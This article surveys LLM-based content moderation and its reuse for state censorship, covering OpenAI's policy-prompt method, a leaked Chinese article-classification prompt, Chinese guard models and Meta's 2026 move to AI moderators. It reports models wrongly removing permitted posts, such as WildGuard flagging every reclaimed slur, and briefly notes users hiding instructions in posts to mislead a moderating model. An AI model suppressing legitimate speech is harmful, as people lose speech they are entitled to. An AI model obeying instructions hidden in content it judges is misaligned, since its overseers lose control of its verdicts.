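# Content moderation by language models and its reuse for censorship

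## OpenAI's 2023 proposal and why the method has two uses

Content moderation is deciding which user posts a platform removes, restricts, labels or leaves up under its rules. The largest platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so software makes many of the decisions. Since 2023, large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on vast amounts of text that can follow written instructions, have begun to take over part of this work. An LLM can judge whether a post breaks a given set of rules, including a platform's content rules or a government's rules against dissent.

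Censorship is the suppression of speech that people have a right to make, though people dispute whether the word applies to a private company acting on its own. Automated moderation can suppress legitimate speech because it enforces a repressive policy, or because it enforces a decent one badly and removes posts that break no rule. The second problem is called over-removal, and each mistaken removal is a false positive.

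### From word lists to trained classifiers

The earliest tools worked much like a search function. A keyword filter blocks any post that contains a word on a list. Hash-matching turns a known file, such as an image of child abuse, into a short string of characters and compares new uploads with the stored strings. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the music service Spotify, notes that these tools catch exact matches but miss minor alterations.

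Later tools learned from examples. A classifier is a model that sorts content into fixed categories, such as "violates" and "does not violate". To build one, policy staff write guidelines, annotators use them to label many posts, and engineers train the model until its outputs match the labels. Facebook wrote in 2017 that it had fairly recently started using AI against extremist posts. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content the company removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. That figure doesn't measure how many removals were mistakes. In a 2026 post on this history, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, dates the big expansion to 2020, when the pandemic suddenly shrank the human moderation workforce. Platforms relied on automation and continued using it afterward.

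A classifier of this kind is never given the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the announcement of a later moderation model, explains that the classifier has to infer the rule from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common. So when a company changes a rule, some of the old labels become wrong, somebody has to produce new ones, and engineers have to retrain the model. Palla and colleagues add that revising old labels is often impractical. Rule changes are also a problem for human moderators, who need time to absorb a new rule and do not all interpret it the same way.

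### Judging posts and refusing to answer

The same LLM can moderate posts and power a chatbot that refuses some requests, but refusal and moderation are different. A refusal denies an answer to the person who asked for it, while moderation involves judging, and possibly removing, what one person wrote for others to read.

OpenAI contrasted its moderation method with Constitutional AI, a technique from its competitor Anthropic that relies mainly on a model's own internalised judgement of what is safe. A moderation model, by contrast, is supposed to judge content by the platform's policy. From the start, press coverage confused using a model to moderate with controlling what a model itself writes. Semafor's August 2023 report on OpenAI's proposal moved straight from GPT-4 as a moderator to hackers trying to make chatbots produce forbidden text, which does not test how well a model moderates.

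### The procedure of August 2023

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation*, published on 15 August 2023, describes a loop between a policy expert and GPT-4, which was then the company's most advanced model.

The expert first writes a policy, such as "Remove posts that threaten violence against a person." The expert then picks a few example posts and labels them by hand to make what OpenAI calls a golden set. One of the posts is a complaint about local politics: "Mayor Dunn is a liar and a coward who sold our park to his friends. Throw him out in May." The expert labels it as permitted.

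GPT-4 now receives the policy and the same posts, without the expert's labels, and assigns its own. Where the labels differ, the expert asks GPT-4 to explain its choice. Suppose it marked the post about the mayor as a violation and explained that "throw him out" describes physical force. The expert sees that the policy doesn't mention figures of speech, and adds a sentence saying that calls to remove someone from office, however heated, are not threats. GPT-4 labels the posts again under the new wording, and the process repeats until the expert is satisfied.

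The company then applies the finished policy to live posts. Running a very large model on every post is expensive, so OpenAI suggests an optional last step of training a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels. If the small model learns only from labels, it is a classifier of the older kind and will need new labels whenever the policy changes. But GPT-4 can write those labels, which a company once needed a workforce to produce.

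OpenAI claimed that the method cut the time needed to develop and revise a policy from months to hours. It also said the method would make labels more consistent, because people interpret long policies differently, and reduce the psychological harm to moderators who spend their days looking at abuse. It conceded that a model's judgements may carry biases from its training, and that people would have to monitor and check the results.

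In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators and worse than experienced ones, as both Semafor and VentureBeat's *OpenAI promotes GPT-4 as a way to reduce burden* reported. Dave Willner, who had recently run trust and safety at OpenAI and whom the company's post thanks, called it competitive with the median moderator in at least some categories. Alex Stamos of the Stanford Internet Observatory said that his students had tested GPT-4 against other tools and that it often did better. These assessments are of a model more than three years old, so they are no guide to how accurate current models are.

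The claim about consistency met doubts at once, and the doubts have held up better than the claim. Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* pointed out in 2023 that an LLM can give different outputs for the same input, which is a problem in a field where unfair treatment is a constant complaint. It also doubted that GPT-4 would explain its own reasoning accurately, and the whole loop depends on those explanations being useful. Outputs still vary. In *CaseLaw*, a paper from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol summarise the same posts five times for a system that looks up similar past cases. For 11.6% of the safe posts, the five closest cases changed from run to run.

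### A new rule now needs only new text

Palla and colleagues call this approach policy-as-prompt. The written rules go into the model's instructions, and the model judges each post by them. Adding a rule used to require new training data or retrained staff, but now it can be done by editing a paragraph of those instructions.

The post about the mayor stays up under the rule against threats, with its added sentence. If that rule is replaced with one against insulting officials, the post comes down because it calls the mayor a liar and a coward. The model, the post and the software around them are the same in both cases. The improvement loop would also work the same way. An official who found that sarcastic posts were slipping through could build a golden set of sarcastic posts, study the disagreements and add a sentence about sarcasm, just as the expert did for figures of speech. The method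 is therefore dual-use, meaning that it can serve both a legitimate and a harmful purpose without technical change.

Real policies can change in subtler ways, and Lu and colleagues built a test from one such change. They collected 50,000 public posts from Xiaohongshu and had 20 expert moderators grade how far each set men and women against each other. After the company's content-safety experts added four exemptions to the rule, 10,000 of the unaltered posts received a different grade. One exemption covers posts that give legal knowledge or advice on avoiding risks, as long as they do not connect it to real social events or public controversies. An explanation of domestic violence law could therefore qualify, but not if it were attached to a case in the news. Whether this condition is a sensible measure against flame wars or a way of keeping the law out of the news is a question about the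 policy that cannot be settled by examining the software.

Engineers reasonably count this responsiveness as a merit. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate images, tests whether a model changes its decision about the same image when a different policy requires it. A model that does well on such a test is a better moderator for a platform whose rules change, and it would also be a better tool for a censor in the same position.

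### The inference from moderation to censorship

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024), a long survey of open problems in AI safety, notes that moderation has become one of the main uses of LLMs, citing OpenAI's post. It argues that this indicates LLMs could also be used for surveillance and censorship.

Human censors make errors, and writers get past them with phrasing that looks harmless or by putting the critical passage where a tired reader will miss it. Automated censorship of text relies mostly on matching keywords, which anyone can evade by choosing other words. An LLM responds to what a passage means, so it could address both weaknesses, and do so at scale. Combined with software that transcribes speech, it could cover phone calls too.

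The survey cites a single source for the link between moderation and censorship, Ethan Edwards's *Large language models will be great for censorship* (2023), an online essay written during a summer programme for AI-safety researchers. Edwards told GPT-4 to play a censor in Tsarist Russia and gave it passages from *What Is to Be Done?*, the 1863 novel by Nikolay Chernyshevsky that later inspired Lenin. Chernyshevsky wrote the novel in prison, and two real censors approved it. GPT-4 found nothing wrong with a passage about the protagonist's struggles, but it flagged one about a commune of seamstresses as potentially subversive. Edwards estimated that a fast reader would need about six hours to read the roughly 120,000 words that the *New York Times* publishes in a day. GPT-4 could process them almost instantly for $7.20, and the cheaper ChatGPT model could do so for 36 cents.

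This demonstration covers only a few passages, and Edwards acknowledges that so simple a prompt would probably produce far too many false positives. Edwards argues that this would not matter, because censorship works mainly by deterrence. If the system flags many innocent posts, people will complain but avoid posting anything close to what is banned, which is what the regime wants.

Neither text reports a government using an LLM in this way. Edwards predicts that it is "only a matter of time" and suspects that enterprising censors or technology companies in China will eventually try. Edwards also distinguishes between the two jobs described above, since a state may be nervous about chatbots because it cannot fully control what they write, and still want the same technology for sifting what its citizens write. Anwar and colleagues say that examples already exist, but the two they cite are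 opinion pieces in Al Jazeera. The 2020 piece is about a domestic terrorism law that could quash dissent in the United States, and the 2021 piece is about the suppression of Palestinian accounts on social media. Both are older than GPT-4, so neither can show a censor using it.

The closest thing to a real case appears in the comments under Edwards's essay. A reader pointed to school districts in Iowa, such as Mason City, that had asked ChatGPT whether particular books contained a sex act and removed them from libraries if the answer was yes. Edwards had looked into it and replied that the officials seemed to have given the model only the titles. A title is a poor basis for judging a book, so the case suggests that an institution may hand such decisions to a model without first checking whether the model can make them well.

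The argument is sound as a claim about what LLMs make possible, but it leaves open whether anyone has used them for censorship. A censor would first have to find them affordable and better than the filters already in place. Another commenter doubted both, at least for the volume of text on social media, which is much larger than a newspaper's daily output. A leaked Chinese dataset that surfaced later is evidence of what somebody was actually building.

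### gpt-oss-safeguard

In 2023 anyone copying OpenAI's method had to send their posts to OpenAI's servers, so the company could, at least in principle, turn a customer away. That changed on 29 October 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models made for this task. They are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained models, and the licence lets people use, modify and deploy them freely. The models run on hardware that the user controls, and OpenAI does not offer them through ChatGPT or its paid interface. The larger one fits on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

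The model takes a policy and a piece of content, and returns a verdict and its reasoning. OpenAI gives mild examples, such as a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to catch fake reviews. But the developer always chooses the policy. OpenAI had trained an internal version to follow given policies by rewarding it for matching expert judgements about how those policies apply.

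OpenAI names two limitations. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate, and the model takes so much time and computing power that it is hard to run on everything a platform carries. To address the second limitation, OpenAI proposes using small, fast classifiers to select the content the model should examine, and a censor with too few chips could do the same.

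### Whether the text decides the verdict

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that written rules alone cannot fully govern a model's behaviour. A moderator's rules are only one of several sets of instructions to the model, and those of the company that made it take priority. Users can also hide instructions in their posts to mislead the model.

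Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments, and its point about layers weakens when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines and writes every instruction themselves. Other people's measurements support the general claim, though. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had labelled, and rewrote the policy in several styles while keeping its meaning nearly constant. Policies with bullet points and sections gave the best accuracy, and wordy descriptions gave the worst. Two versions, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, were 78.9% and 79.0% accurate but produced different verdicts on some of the same requests, so small changes in punctuation or phrasing can change the outcome for an individual user.

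In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight LLM-based systems on slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. Only the systems with the policy in the prompt could be steered. Even in those systems, spelling out definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions, which is roughly what Techdirt had feared about the explanations.

In the Xiaohongshu test, a model working from the written policy alone was often wrong. Its precision, meaning the share of posts it put in a risk grade that belonged there, ranged from about 40% to 57% across the four grades. A version of the same model trained on labelled posts averaged 77% under the original rule and 65% after exemptions were added. The rule change hurt the trained model more, as one would expect, but it was still well ahead. I would not rely on the exact numbers, because Lu and colleagues were promoting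 a rival method and the model they prompted was a mid-sized open one.

Neumann and colleagues conclude that LLMs should only assist human moderators, because users must be able to contest a removal and a model cannot take responsibility for one. This requirement applies to platforms that owe their users a fair ruling. A censor has no such duty, and if Edwards is right about deterrence, quite a few wrong verdicts may even help the censor. Unreliability is therefore a bigger obstacle to legitimate moderation than to censorship. Edwards does allow for a limit, since people who find that they cannot even grumble to friends about the bureaucracy may take their conversations somewhere the state cannot read them.

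## A leaked Chinese dataset for classifying posts

In 2023 Edwards suspected that somebody in China would eventually use an LLM to sift what people write. In March 2025 Charles Rollet reported for TechCrunch, a technology news site, on files that look like an attempt to do so. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, had found them in an unsecured database on a server belonging to Baidu, the Chinese search company. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* puts the collection at 300 gigabytes and 133,000 items. The newest entries date from December 2024, according to vpnMentor.

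The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, analysed a small part of the dataset. The items in that part are articles, from state-media announcements to opinion pieces by independent bloggers, and each comes with the same instruction to an LLM. The instruction describes the model as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" that must analyse the whole article and choose a category. Its stated purpose is to filter information for public opinion monitoring services.

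Some of the 38 categories are harmless, such as culture and sports, but three are labelled "highest priority": military matters, social developments and current affairs. The social category covers social problems, disputes over people's livelihoods, and emergencies. Examples in the files include the story of a doctor imprisoned for fraudulent diagnoses and advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. The prompt lists Taiwan's political situation under current affairs, which the China Media Project describes as the only explicit example in the list. TechNadu's *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online* also mentions political satire and labour disputes among the flagged subjects, and Rollet's report adds food-safety scandals.

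### A prompt that sorts by subject

The method closely resembles OpenAI's, in that a general-purpose model labels texts according to written instructions. When the China Media Project pasted the prompt and an article into Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, the chatbot returned one of the listed categories in a format that other software can read. Adding a 39th category would take one more line of text. The labels could also be used to train another model, much as OpenAI suggested doing with GPT-4's labels.

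But this prompt mostly sorts articles by subject, whereas a platform's policy describes what a post can do wrong. An article's accuracy seems to make no difference to its category. The files even include pieces that follow the official line, such as a bulletin about goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers on their Himalayan border. Under this prompt, the post calling Mayor Dunn a liar would probably go into current affairs, and so would a post praising the mayor. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a survey of risks from before ChatGPT, gives a blunter hypothetical example in which a user asks a model to flag any content that criticises the government. Of the subjects in the leak, political satire comes closest to that.

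For people who post, the larger difference is that a platform with published rules at least lets them read those rules and argue that a removed post complied. The people whose articles ended up in this database had no way of knowing that a model was classifying their writing, and the categories became public only because someone left a server open. They also can't tell what, if anything, happened because of the label.

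### Who wrote it, and for what

The files do not identify their author. The database was on a Baidu server, but this is only weak evidence that Baidu created it, because Baidu sells cloud services and a customer could have put it there. The China Media Project rightly cautions that it could not confirm Baidu as the source, but later in the same article it treats the dataset as Baidu's and infers that the company is automating its reviewers' work.

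Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the data and called it clear evidence that the Chinese government or its affiliates planned to use LLMs to make repression more effective. Michael Caster of Article 19, a free-expression group, pointed to the files' use of "public opinion work", a term people commonly associate with China's internet regulator. The Chinese embassy in Washington told TechCrunch that it opposed groundless attacks and slanders against China, and that China attached great importance to developing ethical AI. The embassy did not say who made the dataset or why.

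A private company could plausibly have created the dataset. Public opinion monitoring (*yuqing*) is the Chinese industry and state practice of tracking and managing online discussion. The China Media Project traces the industry to June 2007, when word spread online that a brick kiln complex in Shanxi province had held more than 400 migrant workers, some of them children, in conditions like slavery. Public anger spread faster than the state could control it. By 2008 state media, technology companies and universities were setting up centres to spot such stories early. Local governments made up 57% of the industry's clients in 2013, and companies worried about their brands also bought the service. The German Marshall Fund (2026), a US think tank, describes a large for-profit market that has begun to use generative AI.

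A firm in this trade could have written the prompt for paying customers without any order from the Chinese government. If "affiliates" includes such a firm, Xiao's reading is fairly well supported. But the files do not contain the evidence needed to support it as a claim about the government's own plans.

The files also don't show that anybody deleted anything. Monitoring can even be a reason to leave a post up. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) argues that authoritarian rulers want to stop angry citizens from organising but also want to know how angry those citizens are, and that silencing people destroys this information. A local government that receives a daily list of articles about unpaid wages could delete the articles, arrest the writers or get the wages paid.

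### Systems that act on a flag

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, provides better evidence of flags that lead to removal. It draws on product descriptions, procurement documents and job advertisements. (The person who wrote the China Media Project's analysis was one of the report's outside reviewers, so the two sources are not fully independent.) Chinese law makes platforms police their own users, so every platform needs a filter, and the largest companies sell theirs to the rest.

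Baidu's version uses its Ernie models to screen text, images, audio and video. It withholds flagged content from feeds and search results, slows the spread of borderline items and raises the risk scores of repeat offenders. Clients can install it on their own servers. Tencent, which owns WeChat, offers a system that can also check nicknames and group messages in workplace chats. Users have no formal way to appeal.

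Much of this is ordinary moderation. Baidu's product looks for pornography and abusive advertising, which most platforms elsewhere also restrict. It also looks for "prohibited content", where political rules would apply. Even the product names are hard to classify as moderation or censorship. Ryan and colleagues call one Baidu product the "Content Censoring Platform" and another the "Human–Machine Review Platform", but both Chinese names use the same word, *shenhe*.

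Automated censorship does not always need an LLM. In his essay *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026) describes undelivered messages that a keyword filter could have stopped. After microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about living to 150, a WeChat user joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality, and the message never arrived. Another user tried the same phrase, and that message did not arrive either.

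### Minority languages and other countries

Commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly because the market for those languages is small. Ryan and colleagues found that the state is funding models for these languages instead. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops LLMs in all four. On its website, the laboratory describes its goal as a "public-opinion prevention and control platform", which would detect topics, track trends and give early warnings from text, pictures and video.

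The laboratory also wants to cover the countries of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The languages are also spoken outside China, with more than a million Uyghur speakers living in Central Asia and Turkey. A Chinese AI association argued in a 2022 white paper that language barriers were hampering counterterrorism and public opinion analysis in neighbouring countries.

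Most of this is stated intention. According to the report's summary, tests have begun in some cases, but the chapter on minority languages documents only funding, models and research projects. It describes no working system that monitors posts in Tibetan or public opinion in Kazakhstan. In 2025 at least one employer was still advertising for a human reviewer who knew Tibetan and Uyghur. Law also cites the research group InterSecLab, whose separate study of leaked material found that China exports censorship technology. But the AI in those systems looks for suspicious users and patterns in network traffic rather than judging posts by a written policy.

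### Political categories in downloadable models

Political categories also appear in moderation software that anyone can download. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3Guard models check what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots answer. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists "Politically Sensitive Topics" among their safety categories. Despite its broad name, the category covers only the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. The falsehood must also risk deceiving the public or causing social harm, so truthful criticism of a government would not qualify.

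In practice the model flags more than that. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, tested it on 665 Taiwanese texts for Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese operator that was developing a rival model. In strict mode, which treats everything the model considers "controversial" as unsafe, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 texts, 18 of them about politics. One asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. The looser setting produced about a third as many false positives. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless texts, against 3.9% for Qwen3Guard, so a Chinese origin does not explain over-blocking in general. Chu and colleagues did not analyse how many of gpt-oss-safeguard's errors were political.

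*SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model that adapts to written policies, has a broader political category. It includes advocacy of fundamental change to a political system and malicious caricature of political leaders, even when the content contains no falsehood. A platform that adopted this list as a default would have a rule against some kinds of peaceful dissent.

### How repression starves a classifier

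A classifier meant to catch dissent has to learn from examples of dissent, but repression makes those scarce because people keep quiet or switch to puns, homophones and allusions. Scholars call this the "authoritarian data problem", after the title of an article by Yang and Roberts.

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested how repression affects the accuracy of automated censorship. Farrell reports that Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo with a political-sensitivity model used by a Chinese social media company. Yang writes in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises, when censors most need the system to work. Training on more of the same censored posts barely helped, but training on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people had written more freely, improved accuracy.

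Law, however, reads the research as showing that the extra foreign data does not make up for the bias, because political talk inside China often differs sharply from what people post on Western platforms. Both accounts can be right if the Twitter posts improve the classifier without fully correcting the bias. Most of the remaining bias probably involves coded speech, since the code used on Weibo in a given month may never appear on Twitter.

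So people still do part of the work. An interviewee in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) says Chinese technology companies employ thousands of reviewers solely to spot new memes and teach the AI to recognise them. A new code word therefore works until a reviewer notices it. The job advertisements that Ryan and colleagues collected fit the interviewee's account. Employers ask for "political acumen", most often pay 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), and expect reviewers to report the system's mistakes so that engineers can improve it.

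A censor could also compensate by flagging more posts. Lian argues in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that a lower threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, who may then turn against the regime. Edwards expected the same false positives to frighten people into silence. Which reaction is more common probably depends on how much complaint the regime had tolerated before.

### Whether an LLM avoids the shortage

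Yang's results concern a model that learns what is sensitive from censored data. An LLM given a written rule may not share this weakness. Its training text comes from much of the world and probably includes uncensored Chinese from Taiwan and from emigrants, the sort of data that improved Yang's classifier. A censor can also write a rule against mocking the leader without supplying examples of mockery. When a reviewer spots a new code word, the censor can add it to the prompt in a minute without retraining the model.

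This may not be enough. A model's training data can't include puns invented after it was trained, and the sheets of paper that protesters held up against China's COVID-19 restrictions were blank, so there was no text for a model to read. Ryan and colleagues also describe a Chinese national standard that requires providers of generative AI to exclude any training source in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable information". Strict filtering could bring the shortage back, although a censor could get around it by using a foreign open-weight model. In the Xiaohongshu test, the model that had only the written policy was less precise than the one trained on labelled posts. But those posts were about antagonism between men and women, a subject on which Chinese users still write openly enough to provide thousands of examples.

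Nobody appears to have repeated Yang's experiment with an LLM and a written rule in place of the trained classifier to see whether accuracy still drops when a crisis begins.

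## Meta's replacement of human moderators with AI in 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes its rules, so over-removal is a greater risk to its users than secret categories of banned content. Concern about over-removal grew in 2026, when Meta began giving its human reviewers' work to LLMs.

### The March announcement

For years Meta had used AI to find spam and abuse, and had paid people at outside firms such as Accenture to review posts. On 19 March 2026 it announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps and rely less on those firms (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported the same day that the new tools are built on LLMs.

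Meta said it would deploy the systems only once they consistently did better than its existing methods, and it reported early results. In one test, AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams had, with an error rate more than 60% lower. AI also caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had noticed. User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages.

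These results all concern fraud, impersonation, hijacked accounts and solicitation, which few people would defend as speech. The announcement gives no results for satire, hate speech or political argument, which are harder to judge and where wrongful removals do more damage to public debate. Meta also said its rules would stay the same and people would "continue to play a key role" in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against account bans.

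### Fewer people to check the software

By June, according to the Financial Times, LLMs had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers. The German technology site heise, summarizing that report in *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), adds that Meta wanted AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Informants suggested that the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's huge AI investments. Meta denied this and said the reason was quality. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a post from APC, an international network of digital-rights groups, reports that Meta had also announced 8,000 job cuts in May, some of them in the integrity teams that deal with hate speech and incitement.

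The models learned partly from earlier decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals, whereas OpenAI's 2023 procedure relied on a written policy alone. Meta's models may therefore repeat any mistake that reviewers made consistently. With fewer reviewers, the company will also have fewer new human decisions to train them on when slang or the rules change. During the rollout, Meta told its staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. An error rate measured on one of these models may not hold for the other.

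On 25 November the Guardian published accounts from several Meta employees, whom it did not name. One said that "skeleton teams", some of them half their former size, were now doing the moderation (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The same employee had tried to raise problems with particular teams and found that they no longer existed. Employees said that the AI missed nuance, especially outside English, and often took down posts that should have stayed up. They also said that mistakes had become harder to fix, even for users who knew somebody at the company. One employee said that because software works faster than people, its mistakes can happen at a greater scale (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale*).

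Meta replied that in its latest tests, the newer systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more actual violations. It said any claim that it enforces its rules based on political affiliation or advocacy was baseless.

The employees and the company could both be right about accuracy, because average accuracy can improve while results in some languages get worse. The claim about 98% of people online doesn't rule this out, since a model can process posts in a language and still judge them poorly. The risk is greatest in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train models on. When the Guardian raised restrictions on posts from Palestinians, Meta cited a system that sends Arabic content to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect, but that system works only as long as Meta keeps such moderators.

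Former contract moderators in Kenya, some of whom earned as little as $1.50 an hour, have described severe mental health problems from reviewing graphic material. Sparing people that work would be a gain even if the software were no more accurate than human moderators.

### Which mistakes came from LLMs

In July the New York Times reported on people who had lost their accounts by mistake. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells several of the cases. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. One night in March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material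 after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

A Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said that the company's older tools, rather than the new AI, had banned all five accounts the Times had asked about. If so, the cases are evidence about automation in general, and Meta could cite them as a reason to replace the older tools.

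Meta's handling of appeals is less clear. Constantin writes that Meta had said in March it would give AI more power over appeals as well as bans. Meta's announcement instead said humans would have "a key role" in appeals against account bans, which could still allow software to decide many of them. Constantin calls the rejection of Hanson's appeal automated, but that could mean an LLM, an older tool or a standard reply. AI support has also created risks. In May, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

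In the last quarter of 2025, a bug also more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period". The company did not connect the bug to LLMs.

The most direct evidence against the LLMs comes from an unnamed insider who spoke to the Financial Times. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, this person said that the models still removed harmless posts or shadow-banned them (hid them without telling the author), and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. But this is only one person's account, and it doesn't include the number of errors. The Guardian's sources are harder to use as evidence against the LLMs because they described a mixture of LLMs and older algorithms that even Meta employees find opaque.

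Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, documented 210 account takedown incidents on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. That is about six times the 2025 monthly rate, although some of the increase may come from more people reporting to the group. It also found that Instagram had restricted or suspended accounts supporting President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva during Brazil's election runoff. Meta said that most of the Brazilian takedowns complied with court orders or electoral regulations.

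Meta might remove a political account because an LLM misread a post, an old filter matched something, a judge ordered the removal or someone at the company wanted it gone. One employee said that AI gave the company "plausible deniability". Bot Mutiny notes that the Guardian's report shows neither deliberate political enforcement nor a specific takedown caused by an AI error.

### How a small error rate removes many innocent posts

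Most posts break no rules, so a moderation system can remove many permitted posts even if it rarely makes mistakes about them. Suppose users publish 100 million posts, 1% of which break the rules. A system that removes 90% of the violating posts and 1% of the rest would take down 900,000 posts that broke the rules and 990,000 that did not. Its precision, the share of removed posts that broke the rules, would be about 48%.

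| Posts that break the rules | Innocent posts wrongly flagged | Violating posts removed | Innocent posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 900,000 | 990,000 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 900,000 | 99,000 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47% |

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to about 90%. But if the violation is also ten times rarer, precision falls back to about 47%, even though the system is no more likely to flag an innocent post. A platform's overall precision can therefore be high even when its precision for rare violations is low.

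Meta's published figures resemble the second row. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision from samples of the content it has acted on. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision for that quarter above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that users had produced. If users produced 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million. Meta does not say how far below 0.1% the actual share was.

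Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Precision on Instagram rose while LLMs were taking over much of the human review, which is some evidence that the rollout has not made removals less accurate overall. However, the figures combine the work of LLMs, older tools and people. They also measure decisions about pieces of content, so they are of little use for estimating how many account bans were wrong.

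The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. This is the one improvement Meta explicitly credits to LLMs, which it says closed gaps in enforcement. However, Meta had said in March that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, so the new method may account for some or all of the drop.

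If the claim of 13% fewer mistakes means fewer per decision, the total could still rise if the system makes more decisions. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of a million decisions wrong, which is 100,000 mistakes. A system with a 13% lower error rate would get 8.7% wrong, or 87,000 mistakes over the same million decisions. It would match the human total at about 1.15 million decisions (1 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 1.15) and make 174,000 mistakes at two million.

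It is unknown whether Meta has passed that point. If its decisions had grown by only 10%, in line with the extra violations found, total mistakes would have fallen by about 4%. In the test on sexual solicitation, the number of violations found doubled, but the mistake rate fell enough that total mistakes could still have dropped by a fifth. However, LLMs make it practical to judge posts that no company would have paid a person to read, so the number of decisions could plausibly have grown by well over 15%.

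### Who bears the errors

Wrongful removals affect some groups more than others. Chance and Chang's audit measures this for reclaimed slurs. It uses 300 social media posts, 100 each for a slur against Black people, one against gay people and one against women. At least five annotators from the targeted community had labelled each post on the assumption that its author also belonged to the community, but a moderation system usually lacks this information.

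Four of the eight systems were general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and a small Llama model from Meta. The other four were related moderation models. Chance and Chang expected the general-purpose models to do better because of their wider training, but neither type consistently did.

The systems agreed poorly with the annotators, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About 59% of the posts used a slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation beat that figure, and only when the prompt included explicit definitions. The systems did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where only one model scored above chance, at 0.04.

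One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every post that used a reclaimed slur as harmful. The test was a somewhat unfair measure of it, because WildGuard was built mainly to check conversations with chatbots and Chance and Chang treated any harmful flag as a judgment that the slur was derogatory. But a platform that used WildGuard on ordinary posts would still get those flags.

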